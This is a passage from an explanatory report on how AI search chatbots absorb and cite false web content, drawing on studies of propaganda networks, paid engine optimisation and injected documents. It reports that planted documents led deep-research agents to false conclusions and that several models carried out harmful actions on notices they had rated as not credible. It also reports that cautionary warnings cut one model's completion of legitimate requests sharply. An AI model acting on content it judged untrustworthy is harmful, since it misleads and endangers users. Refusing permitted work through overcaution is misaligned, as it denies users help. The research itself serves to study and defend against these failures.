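Asking the same questions with search switched off would help show whether the claims had also entered the training data. The studies of the Pravda network provide little evidence on whether this happened. The claims could have entered indirectly through Wikipedia, which many developers use for training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Pravda pages cited as sources there. The most useful evidence is held by AI companies, which have records of the pages each search returned and which of those pages the model did not use.

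The existing evidence suggests that false pages get into search results more because other coverage is scarce than because the false pages are numerous. In the experiment with 56 made-up claims, one invented page was often enough, while millions of Pravda articles produced two links in 300 answers about a heavily reported war. Deliberate campaigns can still do harm, but they probably have the best chance on subjects that journalists have neglected.

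Removing the Pravda sites from search results would not solve the problem either. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the marked results, because the same narratives also appeared on mainstream sites. Maristany de las Casas describes a case in which ChatGPT cited an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. The link appeared alongside verified sources, and nothing in its address showed that the article came from RT.

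### The sites that chatbots favour

Even when many pages are available, chatbots cite some websites more than others. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai put 120 questions about products, technology, news and personal experience to ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Grok, Perplexity and several Chinese chatbots. Their paper, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, reports 17,211 citations of 6,356 websites. The 20 most-cited sites accounted for between 20.5% and 70.8% of the citations, depending on the service.

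The most-cited sites differed between services, partly for commercial reasons. On three Chinese services, sites owned by the service's parent company received 6 to 14 times the share of citations they received on other services. A false page that one chatbot cites repeatedly may therefore never appear in another's answers, so testing one product is a poor way to judge the others.

On average, about 13 of a service's 20 most-cited sites let ordinary users post. A frequently cited site may therefore have no editor who checks a claim before a chatbot presents it as evidence. The researchers checked the sites and not each page, so ordinary users may not have written the cited pages.

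To test the consequences, Liu and colleagues published articles about a concept they had invented. Eight of the ten services cited the articles within seven days. After a service first cited them, it did so in 63% of its answers on average, and 32% of answers included details the researchers had made up. The researchers also published articles arguing a position on a subject already widely discussed online. Only three services cited those, and the equivalent figures were 19% and 3.5%. Existing coverage probably diluted the new articles, as the data-void explanation predicts, though the two subjects also differed in other ways.

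The number of articles also had some effect. In a separate test with six invented subjects, the subject with one article received 24 citations, while the one with 20 articles received 128, about five times as many. Each subject was different, so the number of articles may not explain the whole increase. Still, the result suggests that flooding may help a false claim in a void, even if one page is enough to introduce it.

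The researchers deleted their articles after 11 days, but several services still cited them during the next four days. The services may have been using stored copies or search indexes that had not yet been updated. They could likewise keep citing a false story after its publisher retracts it.

Some companies now sell this kind of visibility as generative engine optimisation, a term adapted from search engine optimisation, the older business of helping websites rank higher in search results. Liu and colleagues found 13 such services, with advertised prices in the English-language market ranging from $29 to $2,500 a month. The services mainly offer to make brands more visible in chatbots' answers, which doesn't require false claims. But when the researchers paid one of them $14 to promote a made-up research topic, it published 13 posts within half an hour. An hour later, a Chinese chatbot cited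 one of the posts and repeated invented details from it.

That single purchase shows that one of these services would promote a fabricated topic and that a chatbot would accept the result, but it can't show how often such services succeed. Readers would have had little chance of noticing, because a link in an answer doesn't reveal whether somebody paid for the page behind it.

### Why smaller languages fare worse

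A subject can be well covered in English and still be a data void in Finnish or Igbo. Fewer journalists and fact-checkers write in smaller languages, while a network that translates its articles automatically can add pages in all of them at little cost. Sadeghi cites tests by the *Times* of London and a Nordic research centre in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

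The number of speakers is only part of the explanation. Maristany de las Casas found that Russian state sources appeared at similar rates in answers in five widely spoken European languages, including 12 of 60 answers in Spanish and in Italian, and 9 of 60 in French and in German. All five languages have large, independent news industries. In some other languages, a government supplies much of the available text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which compares web data with a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. It also found that when a model retrieves state media aimed at foreign audiences, its answers about territorial disputes differ more between languages.

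Searching in the wrong language can also miss the relevant pages. When BBC Hindi asked a question about Indian sailors, the search returned English pages with different figures. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, using true and false claims from eight countries or regions, each translated into eight languages. They mainly tested requests to write false articles, but they also built a fact-checking system that searched the web for each claim, discarded sources known to be unreliable, and judged whether the remaining pages supported the claim.

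The system often worked best when the language matched the place, such as Nepali for claims about Nepal. It was most accurate on claims about the United States and still performed poorly in Igbo. The search step reduced the number of false articles by up to 53%, but it also led the system to reject many true claims because it could not find pages that confirmed them. A data void can therefore also lead a chatbot to reject accurate information. If the Port Ellery council really had sold its ambulance and only one small website had reported it, a cautious chatbot might wrongly dismiss the story.

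A chatbot can sometimes fill the gap by searching in more than one language, which few people do for themselves. Mike Caulfield, who researches digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory whose only rebuttal was in Turkish. A chatbot found the rebuttal and summarised it for him.

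## How a model weighs the pages it finds

A retrieved page may contradict another page from the same search or what the model learned in training. A basic system has no separate step for settling such conflicts, so the answer follows whichever version has more influence on the model's prediction.

A model should sometimes trust a page over what it learned in training. If it learned who runs a company and a newer page names a successor, the page is probably right. But if it learned how many counties New York State has and a page gives the wrong number, it should keep its original answer. In the news test by Suzgun and colleagues, models seldom went wrong by overriding good evidence, but the test did not measure how often they defer to a false page.

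### Moving towards a claim

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models change their answers for good reasons. In about 670,000 trials, the researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named news site gave a particular figure, and asked for its answer again. The figure was either correct or the correct answer multiplied by a third, a half, two or three. The 132 news sites varied in popularity and in reliability, which was measured by a score that combines several sets of published ratings.

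Let P1 be the model's first answer, P2 its second, T the truth and C the claim. The size of the update is |P1 − P2|. The improvement the claim offers is |P1 − T| − |C − T|, which is how much closer the claim is to the truth than the model's first answer.

New York State has 62 counties. Suppose a model first answers 60 and a source claims 31. The improvement from adopting the claim is |60 − 62| − |31 − 62| = 2 − 31 = −29. The model would end up 29 counties further from the truth, so it should keep its first answer. If it had first answered 20, the improvement would be 42 − 31 = 11, so adopting the same false claim would bring it 11 counties closer.

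Source discernment is a model's tendency to change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. Ashkinaze and colleagues measure it as the rank correlation between how much the model changes its answer and how reliable the source is. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between how much the model changes its answer and how much the answer improves. Both scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

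Source discernment was close to zero for every model, between 0.02 and 0.06. When two sources made the same claim in answer to the same question, models moved further for the more reliable one in 51–52% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. More than nine in ten of the US chatbot users surveyed agreed that a chatbot should move more for reliable sources.

Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. Across all the trials, models that started with a wrong answer moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it:

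| First answer | After the claim | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept the answer | 28.3% |
| Right | Abandoned it | 8.2% |
| Wrong | Moved towards the truth | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Moved away from the truth | 22.1% |
| Wrong | Did not move | 20.1% |

A model can get a negative score without preferring falsehoods. If it always starts at the truth (T) and copies every claim (C), its update is |C − T| and its improvement is −|C − T|. The claims furthest from the truth then produce the biggest updates, and the correlation is −1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have had a milder version of this problem, since it abandoned 47% of its correct answers when given a wrong figure, more than any other model.

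Models responded more to a site's popularity (a correlation of 0.07) than to its reliability (0.03). Both correlations are tiny, so neither factor decided many answers. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to treat popularity as a rough sign of trustworthiness.

Newer models had better truth discernment than their predecessors in all four comparisons. They also kept more of their correct answers, with GPT-5 keeping 92% and GPT-4o 87%. But source discernment fell from 0.06 in GPT-4o to 0.03 in GPT-5, and it did not improve in any model after GPT-4o. This may be because a model can use general reasoning to reject an implausible number, but needs specific knowledge to tell a reliable news site from an unreliable one.

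Models also handled claims best on the question sets they already answered well. This limits how far outside information can make up for gaps in training, because a model that does poorly on a subject is also worse at picking out the claims that would help.

None of these models searched the web. Each received a site's name and a number, without an article, a date or a competing source. When the team repeated part of the test with two smaller models and told them they had found the claim by searching the web, their source discernment did not detectably change. The test also attributed wrong figures to reliable sites as often as to unreliable ones. This separates trust in a source from the accuracy of its claim, but in practice reliable sites are wrong less often. A model that rejected absurd figures from every source would get a low score for source discernment and still answer well.

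### Searching without reading

A model that does search may never see the full page. In August 2026, for example, Walters, Chen and Toni asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal (*Retrieved but Not Read*, 2026). The model searched PayPal's website, received 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes and linked to an outdated article on the site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, five months earlier.

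The question was one of many about 225 facts that had changed since the models were trained, such as athletes' clubs, companies' revenues and warnings on drug labels. The researchers first tested Luna with its own web search. For each fact, they then gave Luna and five open models (one in two versions) the same saved list of ten search results, which always included a page with the current answer.

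Luna opened no page in 53.6% of cases when it used its own search. With the saved results, the share of cases in which no page was opened ranged from 2.6% to 76.0% across models. When models relied on snippets alone, 6.4% of their answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it.

The model that skipped pages most often was also the least accurate, so this gap does not prove that reading pages prevents errors. The gap was largest for sport, where a snippet gave the player's old club for 70% of the facts and the new club for 72%. A model that read only the snippets could therefore easily find support for either club.

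To test the effect of reading more directly, Walters and colleagues took 50 athletes who had recently moved and asked three of the open models to check a claim that named the former club. Each model had to find the current Wikipedia page in the search results in one version of the test, and received the page with the question in another:

| Model | Endorsed the old club when it had to find the page | Endorsed it when given the page |
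|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

For the first two models, nearly all the errors disappeared once the page was in the input. Gemma had not opened any pages in the search version. Half of Qwen3 8B's errors remained even with the correct page in the input, so not reading the page was only part of the problem.

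Walters and colleagues looked inside the models to see what happens in such cases. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which revises the numbers from the layer below. A technique called the logit lens converts the numbers at any layer into a ranking of possible next words, which shows how the prediction develops. The researchers gave each model a short list of facts that named a player's old club, then the player's current Wikipedia page, and asked for the player's club.

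When Qwen3 8B answered correctly, the new club's score rose above the old club's in the upper layers and stayed there. When it failed, the new club scored higher for a while, but the old club passed it in the last few layers. gpt-oss-20b showed the same reversal, while in Gemma's failures the old club's score rose first and stayed higher. Adding the page raised the new club's score even in failures. The larger difference between successes and failures was in the old club's score, which fell sharply in successes and much less, or not at all, in failures.

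The model can therefore give the old answer even though the page has affected its prediction. The list of facts in the input also named the old club, so training was not the only possible source of that answer. The researchers also did not alter the layers to confirm that these scores caused the answers.

Repeating the question after each page a model opened also helped. It corrected 41 of 157 failures in a harder task, where models had to find the one outdated line in a list of true facts. Some of the errors may have occurred because a long page puts a lot of text between the question and the answer.

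These failures were exceptions, since with search most of the models answered more than 90% of plain questions correctly, and the worst answered 85.8% correctly. The test also used outdated answers, most of which had once been correct, rather than propaganda written to deceive a chatbot. Relying on snippets could still matter for false stories, because a model that never opens the county newspaper's page may miss its denial of the ambulance rumour.

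### When the pages disagree

In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) tested what happens when some of the retrieved text is false. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved text.) The test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, the set about common misconceptions. GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly without any retrieved text, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered 49. Each model then answered again with three passages, which were either relevant extracts from Wikipedia or false explanations in a similar style. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that each model lost:

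| Passages supplied | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three from Wikipedia | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two from Wikipedia, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One from Wikipedia, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

False passages caused some of the losses, but the first row accounts for most of them. GPT-4o lost only three more answers out of 74 when one Wikipedia passage was replaced with a false one. The Wikipedia passages came from an automatic keyword search, so some probably did not contain the answer, and a reply was graded as wrong if it did not state the correct fact.

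The tone of the wrong answers supports this reading. Yigit-Sert scored each one from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive), and GPT-4o's average was 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three from Wikipedia. The average with Wikipedia passages was therefore at most 0.4, so most of those wrong answers must have been hedged. With false passages, the model was much more likely to state the falsehood outright. For example, it said the human brain has 97 billion neurons, though it had earlier answered 86 billion.

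*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that false passages affect models through their content, not merely by giving them more to read. Adding one relevant false passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points on every task and for every model, while adding a relevant true passage raised it. Irrelevant passages, true or false, changed accuracy by at most 6 points, with one exception.

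A source's label also affects a model's answer, at least when it shows what kind of source it is. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about an invented person, place or product, each labelled with an invented source. The models generally used a government agency's table over a newspaper's, and a newspaper's over one from a private individual or social media user. They also more often used tables from newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

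This is consistent with the near-zero source discernment that Ashkinaze and colleagues found. A model can tell from a name that one source is a government registry and another a social media account, but the sources in their study were all news sites, and it is hard to judge a news site's reliability from its name. The Port Ellery Courier would benefit because its name sounds like a newspaper's.

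Repetition could reverse the preference for official sources. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, every model preferred it to a government table that appeared once, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. Naming two users above a single copy of the table shifted the preference by only about 6 points, so the models were responding mainly to the repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

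Copies of a false story could therefore do more damage once the model reads them than their effect on search results suggests. But the experiment was far from normal chatbot use, because it measured the probabilities that older open models gave to multiple-choice answers, without letting them reason step by step.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found a different pattern in deep-research agents, systems that run many searches and then write a long report. The researchers set 100 tasks and added documents supporting a false conclusion to the material the agents could retrieve. Without these documents, no report reached the false conclusion. With one document, an average of 54.7% did, across six combinations of agent software and language model. Adding more documents made little difference, with averages of 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five. The number of documents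 mattered more for Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, which reached the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three.

A difference between the two experiments may explain these results. Schuster and colleagues always supplied a table that directly contradicted the repeated one, but many of the false conclusions in the agents' tasks concerned a method or finding that did not exist, so there may have been no page to contradict them. When nothing contradicts a false claim, a single document can be enough for a model to accept it, as with other data voids.

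The agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the document looked like a research paper, 44.0% when it looked like a news article and 37.5% when it looked like a social media post. Its position in the search results hardly mattered. Timing had the largest effect, as the agents adopted the conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the document arrived before they began their research, but in 85.5% when it arrived just before they wrote the report. Agents that received it early could apparently find something better as they continued their research.

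### Distrusting a source and using it anyway

Five models with web search had checked every document in that experiment and judged it misleading. Three of those models also powered the agents, so the same model could judge a document misleading when asked to check it, yet adopt its conclusion when writing a report.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) examined this gap using impossible statistics. In one scenario, four sources in a workplace chat disagreed about what share of its customers a company kept. Most put the figure at around 82%, but an analyst put it at 49%, with a claimed margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400. That margin is dozens of times too narrow. When the researchers showed six models only the analyst's claim and asked them to review the statistics, the models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time.

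In the full conversation, five models with visible reasoning questioned the statistic in only 12–29% of cases, and even then they endorsed the analyst's claim about half to three-quarters of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, called the margin suspicious but still gave the analyst's figure significant weight. Across all three scenarios, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

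A model's stated preference between two sources can be the opposite of the one its answers show. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible and compared the replies with how the models had resolved conflicting tables. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was the reverse of the actual one. In 139, both preferences favored the same source, but the stated one was usually stronger. Asking a model about a source is therefore informative, but it is not a safe substitute for testing what the model does.

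The gap also appears when models can take actions. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and schedule changes. Each model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received simulated tools and a user's request to act on the notice. Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out the harmful action for 27% of the notices it had rated 3 or lower, three other models did so for 63–73%, and Qwen3 14B did so for 99%.

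The user's request explains part of this. When users simply forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell by almost half, but so did legitimate ones. A model that follows an explicit instruction despite a low rating may be obeying the user rather than relying on the notice, so these results are weaker evidence about chatbots that only answer questions.

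Asking for a rating itself made harmful actions less common, by an average of 15 percentage points. Ashkinaze and colleagues found a similar but smaller benefit when they told models to rate a site's reliability before answering again. Source discernment rose from about 0.03 to 0.09. The models' ratings correlated moderately with the published ones (0.41), and their updates correlated with their own ratings at 0.46. The models therefore made errors both in judging the sites and in applying those judgments.

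Other instructions had mixed results. Telling models to weigh the new claim against their earlier answer according to how reliable its source was made them better at distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones, but it also made them abandon more correct answers. Telling them to check first whether their original answer was right helped them keep it. In a small test in *ConflictScore* (2026), asking a model to assess how trustworthy retrieved documents were raised its TruthfulQA score only from 85.03 to 85.19.

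Pradhan and Goley gave models a checklist that named the exact statistical flaws to look for. They conclude that this produced general scepticism, because every model that relied less on impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones. Their figures are more encouraging for some models. On a scale where 1 means following the analyst completely, the checklist lowered GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics from 0.48 to 0.26, but its reliance on valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54. Two of the open models relied more on the impossible statistics with the checklist. Nobody could write such a checklist without already knowing what was wrong with the source.

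Zhu and colleagues tried to protect the deep-research agents by telling them to verify important claims and by having a second agent check the finished report. In tests on one of the two open systems, each measure reduced the number of false conclusions, but with both in place, between 15% and 62% of reports were still wrong, depending on the model. The second agent searched the same contaminated material, so it could find the false document again and accept it.

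Warnings can also make a model too cautious. When Kanaan and colleagues warned Gemini 3.6 Flash about misleading notices, its rate of harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of legitimate requests it carried out also fell, from 89% to 48%.

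## Whether the links support the answer, and whether readers check

The links beside an answer give readers a last chance to catch a falsehood left in by the search and the model. They help only if the linked pages support the answer and the reader looks at them. In two studies of Google's AI Overviews, the linked pages supported 67% of claims in one and 89% in the other. But in most searches that show an overview, people don't open any outside page.

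### Supported claims and faithful citations

A citation should support the claim and also be faithful, meaning that it points to the page the answer came from. A citation can meet either standard without meeting the other.

Suppose a chatbot answers from its training that Port Ellery has an ambulance, and separate software then attaches a link to the council's minutes. A reader who follows the link will find that the minutes support the claim. But the citation is unfaithful, because the minutes played no part in producing the answer. This matters more when the answer is wrong, because software that looks for a page to match a finished sentence tends to find pages that support it. If the chatbot had written that the mayor sold the ambulance, the closest match would be the Courier's story, not the minutes that contradict it.

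Anyone can test support by reading the cited page. Faithfulness is harder to test because companies rarely show what text the model received, so most researchers measure support. A record of the model's actions can still reveal some unfaithful citations. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna was found to have linked to a PayPal page it had never opened.

A cited source can fully support an answer that is still false, as with the Courier's story. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) presents a way to train models to cite more accurately, but warns against assuming that better citations make answers more factual, partly because a correctly cited passage can mislead when taken out of context.

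### How many claims lack support

In early tests, some links did not work. For Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. They gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The task should have been easy, since a Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results.

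When the tools could not find the article, they seldom declined to answer and instead gave wrong or speculative answers. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. Some links were made up, and others led to syndicated or copied versions of the article, which would support a quotation but credit the wrong site. Tools also miscited publishers that had licensing deals with AI companies. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the tools included Grok-2 and an early version of Grok-3, which newer models have long since surpassed, and because few people ask a chatbot to identify an article from an excerpt.

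In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) of Washington University in St. Louis tested a product that far more people see. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 searches taken from Google's lists of trending queries in the United States. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches, including 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest.

The researchers used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages its overview cited. They call the result "claim fidelity", but it measures whether the cited pages support the claims, not whether the citations were faithful.

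| Result of the comparison | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page states it directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| The cited pages support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for 2025) |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it loops around without entering orbit) |
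| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (another page gave 2023) |

About 11% of the claims, or 10,816, therefore lacked support. The cited pages contained no source for 6,840 of these, contradicted 2,609, and conflicted with each other on 1,367. A claim without a source, such as the one about Coachella tickets, may still be true. The contradicted claims are more worrying, because the overview cites a page as evidence for something the page contradicts.

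A typical overview contained 12 claims, so even a low error rate affects many answers. In 41.9% of the overviews, every claim had support. If unsupported claims were spread randomly, only about a quarter of 12-claim overviews would have none, so they probably cluster in certain overviews. Fewer than half of the claims had support in 2.7% of overviews.

The 11% figure could be too high. The researchers did not read pages on Facebook, YouTube and other social media sites, which made up 14.2% of the links. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches also inflated the 11% figure, because forecast pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. But the comparison counted a claim as supported if any cited page supported it, and a typical overview cited eight, so a reader who opens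 only the link beside a sentence might not find the support.

The automated judgments seem sound, since human checkers agreed with 98 of a sample of 100. However, the model missed about a sixth of the facts when it split overviews into claims. The searches were also an unusual mix, because trending queries are mostly about current events and just over half of these concerned sport. Support was higher than average for health (94.8%) and politics (93.7%), where errors could do more harm.

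Xu and colleagues also measured the quality of the cited sites on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines ratings by experts and the public. The cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary results on the same page. But the quality of an overview's sources was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that they supported (a correlation of 0.045). Finding better pages would therefore do little to stop a model from adding claims that the pages don't contain.

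### More correct answers, less support

AI answers can become more accurate even as the pages they link to support them less often. At the request of the *New York Times*, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the overviews were correct in October 2025, when Gemini 2 produced them, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

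At the February rates, 1,000 overviews would include 910 correct answers and 90 wrong ones. About 510 of the correct answers would contain something the linked pages did not support, and about 400 would be fully supported. A reader who rejected every answer that was not fully supported would reject more correct answers than they accepted.

Most of those 510 answers are less alarming than they sound. Oumi counted an overview as correct if it answered the question, whatever else it contained, and as not fully supported if the links didn't support every claim in it. For example, an overview could name the right river but also give a length that readers couldn't confirm from the links.

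In *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company's own account, the detailed figures cover fewer questions. Oumi could assess both accuracy and support for 1,609 overviews from Gemini 3. Of these, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct with at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong, much as in the calculation above. To compare the two models on the same questions, Oumi had only 158 to work with:

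| Overview | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |

The Decoder reported the same 37% and 56% as shares of correct answers, but in this table they are shares of all answers. The widely reported rise may therefore be based on 158 questions rather than thousands. As a share of correct answers in this smaller set, the rise was from about 42% to about 60%. By either measure, a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

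Support from the linked pages was also a weak guide to whether an answer was right. In the larger set, the pages supported about two-thirds of the claims in correct overviews and about half of those in wrong ones. Some errors would have been easy to catch, as when an overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame but linked to the Hall's website, which lists him as a member. Other errors would have left a careful reader unsure. One overview gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum, drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that contradicted one another.

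A Google spokesperson told the *Times* that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Google prefers a smaller version of the test that its own staff have checked. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two versions. That largely answers the complaint about wrong answers, but not the one about what people search for. OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so ordinary searches probably produce fewer errors. The study also didn't compare the overviews with ordinary search results, as The Decoder points out, so it can't show whether people would be better informed without the overviews.

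There are other reasons for caution. Oumi sells tools for building AI models, and it used one of its own models to judge support. Webb reports that a hand check of 25 correct overviews found few errors in those judgments, but the sample was small. Nobody outside Google knows exactly what text Gemini receives. It may use parts of a page that the link does not highlight, or pages that the overview does not list.

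That uncertainty probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. Oumi found no support for about 33% of claims, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found. But Oumi compared each claim with only the highlighted passages, while Xu and colleagues searched the full text of the cited pages. A fact in the paragraph after a highlighted passage would therefore count as unsupported only in Oumi's test. The studies also used different questions and judging models.

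### Links make answers more trusted

Links raise people's trust in an answer even when some of the links are useless. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults nine answers from an early version of AI Overviews, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Some participants saw the answers with links, and others saw the same text without them. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

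Links raised the trust score by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. These effects were small, though larger among people without a college degree. When each topic was analyzed separately, the increase in trust was statistically significant in only three of the nine.

For seven of the answers, Li and Aral sometimes replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, which made no detectable difference to trust. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page and clicked slightly more, but there was no sign that they noticed the bad ones. The other links in each answer stayed intact, so the experiment does not show how people would react if every link were bad.

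The answer about inflation was, unintentionally, a more severe test. Google's original text recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which counter falling prices, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. Links still raised trust in this answer, even though anyone who read the article's title carefully could have spotted the mistake.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations make people trust an answer more, even when every citation is irrelevant. They invited 303 people to ask ten questions each and showed them short answers from GPT-4 with no citations, one or five. Some people got citations to pages that Google had returned in a search for the text of the answer, while others got citations to random pages from other participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more,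 but five citations didn't increase trust more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none.

The researchers found even the relevant citations only after GPT-4 had written the answer, so those pages could raise trust in an answer they had not helped to produce. The finding that random links lowered trust need not contradict Li and Aral's results, because five unrelated web addresses are much easier to notice than one bad link among several good ones.

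Participants had to move the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), although 42.1% of the people who saw citations checked at least one. Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. When those citations were random, the average rating was 7.55 out of 10, no better than the 7.73 for answers without citations.

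Participants decided for themselves when to check, so those who checked may have trusted the answer less because they already doubted it. Ding and colleagues had predicted the link between checking and lower trust for this reason, treating checking as a sign of distrust. The link therefore doesn't show that checking reduces trust by exposing bad citations. Moving the mouse over a citation number also reveals only an address, so the 9.8% doesn't measure how many people would have read the page.

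People can trust an answer without changing their beliefs. Li and Aral asked people whether an answer about gun control seemed accurate, but not what they thought about gun control before and after reading it. People may rate an answer highly because it repeats what they already believed. Ding and colleagues suspect this is why participants in their experiment trusted political answers more than others, since they may have phrased political questions to suit their own views.

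### How often people look further

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, observed people's ordinary searches instead of asking them to rate answers. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews from Google's results and moved the other results up. More than 95% of participants in this group and the control group either noticed no change or weren't sure. A third group used Google's conversational AI Mode, but many of them dropped out or found ways around it, so the researchers excluded this group from the main comparison.

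On searches where Google would normally show an overview, people who could not see it made an average of 0.61 clicks to outside websites, not counting advertisements. People who could see it made 0.38, or 38% fewer. The share of searches with no such click was 54% in the first group and 72% in the second. On searches that would not have produced an overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Only overviews at the top of the page had an effect.

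If 72% of searches lead to no outside website, people can have checked an overview by opening a cited page straight from the results in at most 28% of searches. The true figure must be lower, because many of the remaining clicks went to ordinary results. But fewer clicks don't necessarily mean less checking. Without an overview, people often click simply to find an answer, which an accurate overview can give them directly. Removing the overviews did not change how satisfied people were with their searches, though the visits publishers lose to overviews may eventually leave them with less money for reporting.

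People can also check an answer without opening its links. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that gave the wrong answer to three of them. Every chatbot answer included working links, and a button beside the chatbot opened a Google search. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

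Most people either opened, for all six questions, at least one web page that was not an AI tool (82 people) or never opened one (63). The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of those pages. Most people who checked ran their own searches, so counting clicks on citations would have missed nearly all of the checking.

Yazan and colleagues found no sign that people checked wrong answers more often than right ones. Their general trust in chatbots mattered most. People with more trust were less likely to open other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot again, which helped when the chatbot was right but hurt when it was wrong. People who thought they knew the subject were also more likely to accept a wrong answer. People agreed more with the chatbot's errors when it was friendly, with emojis and an enthusiastic tone, than when it was neutral.

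The number of ordinary web pages people opened did not predict whether they answered correctly. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better, but this could reflect differences between the people more than what the tools told them, since a person who used more AI sources than usual on a question was no more accurate on it.

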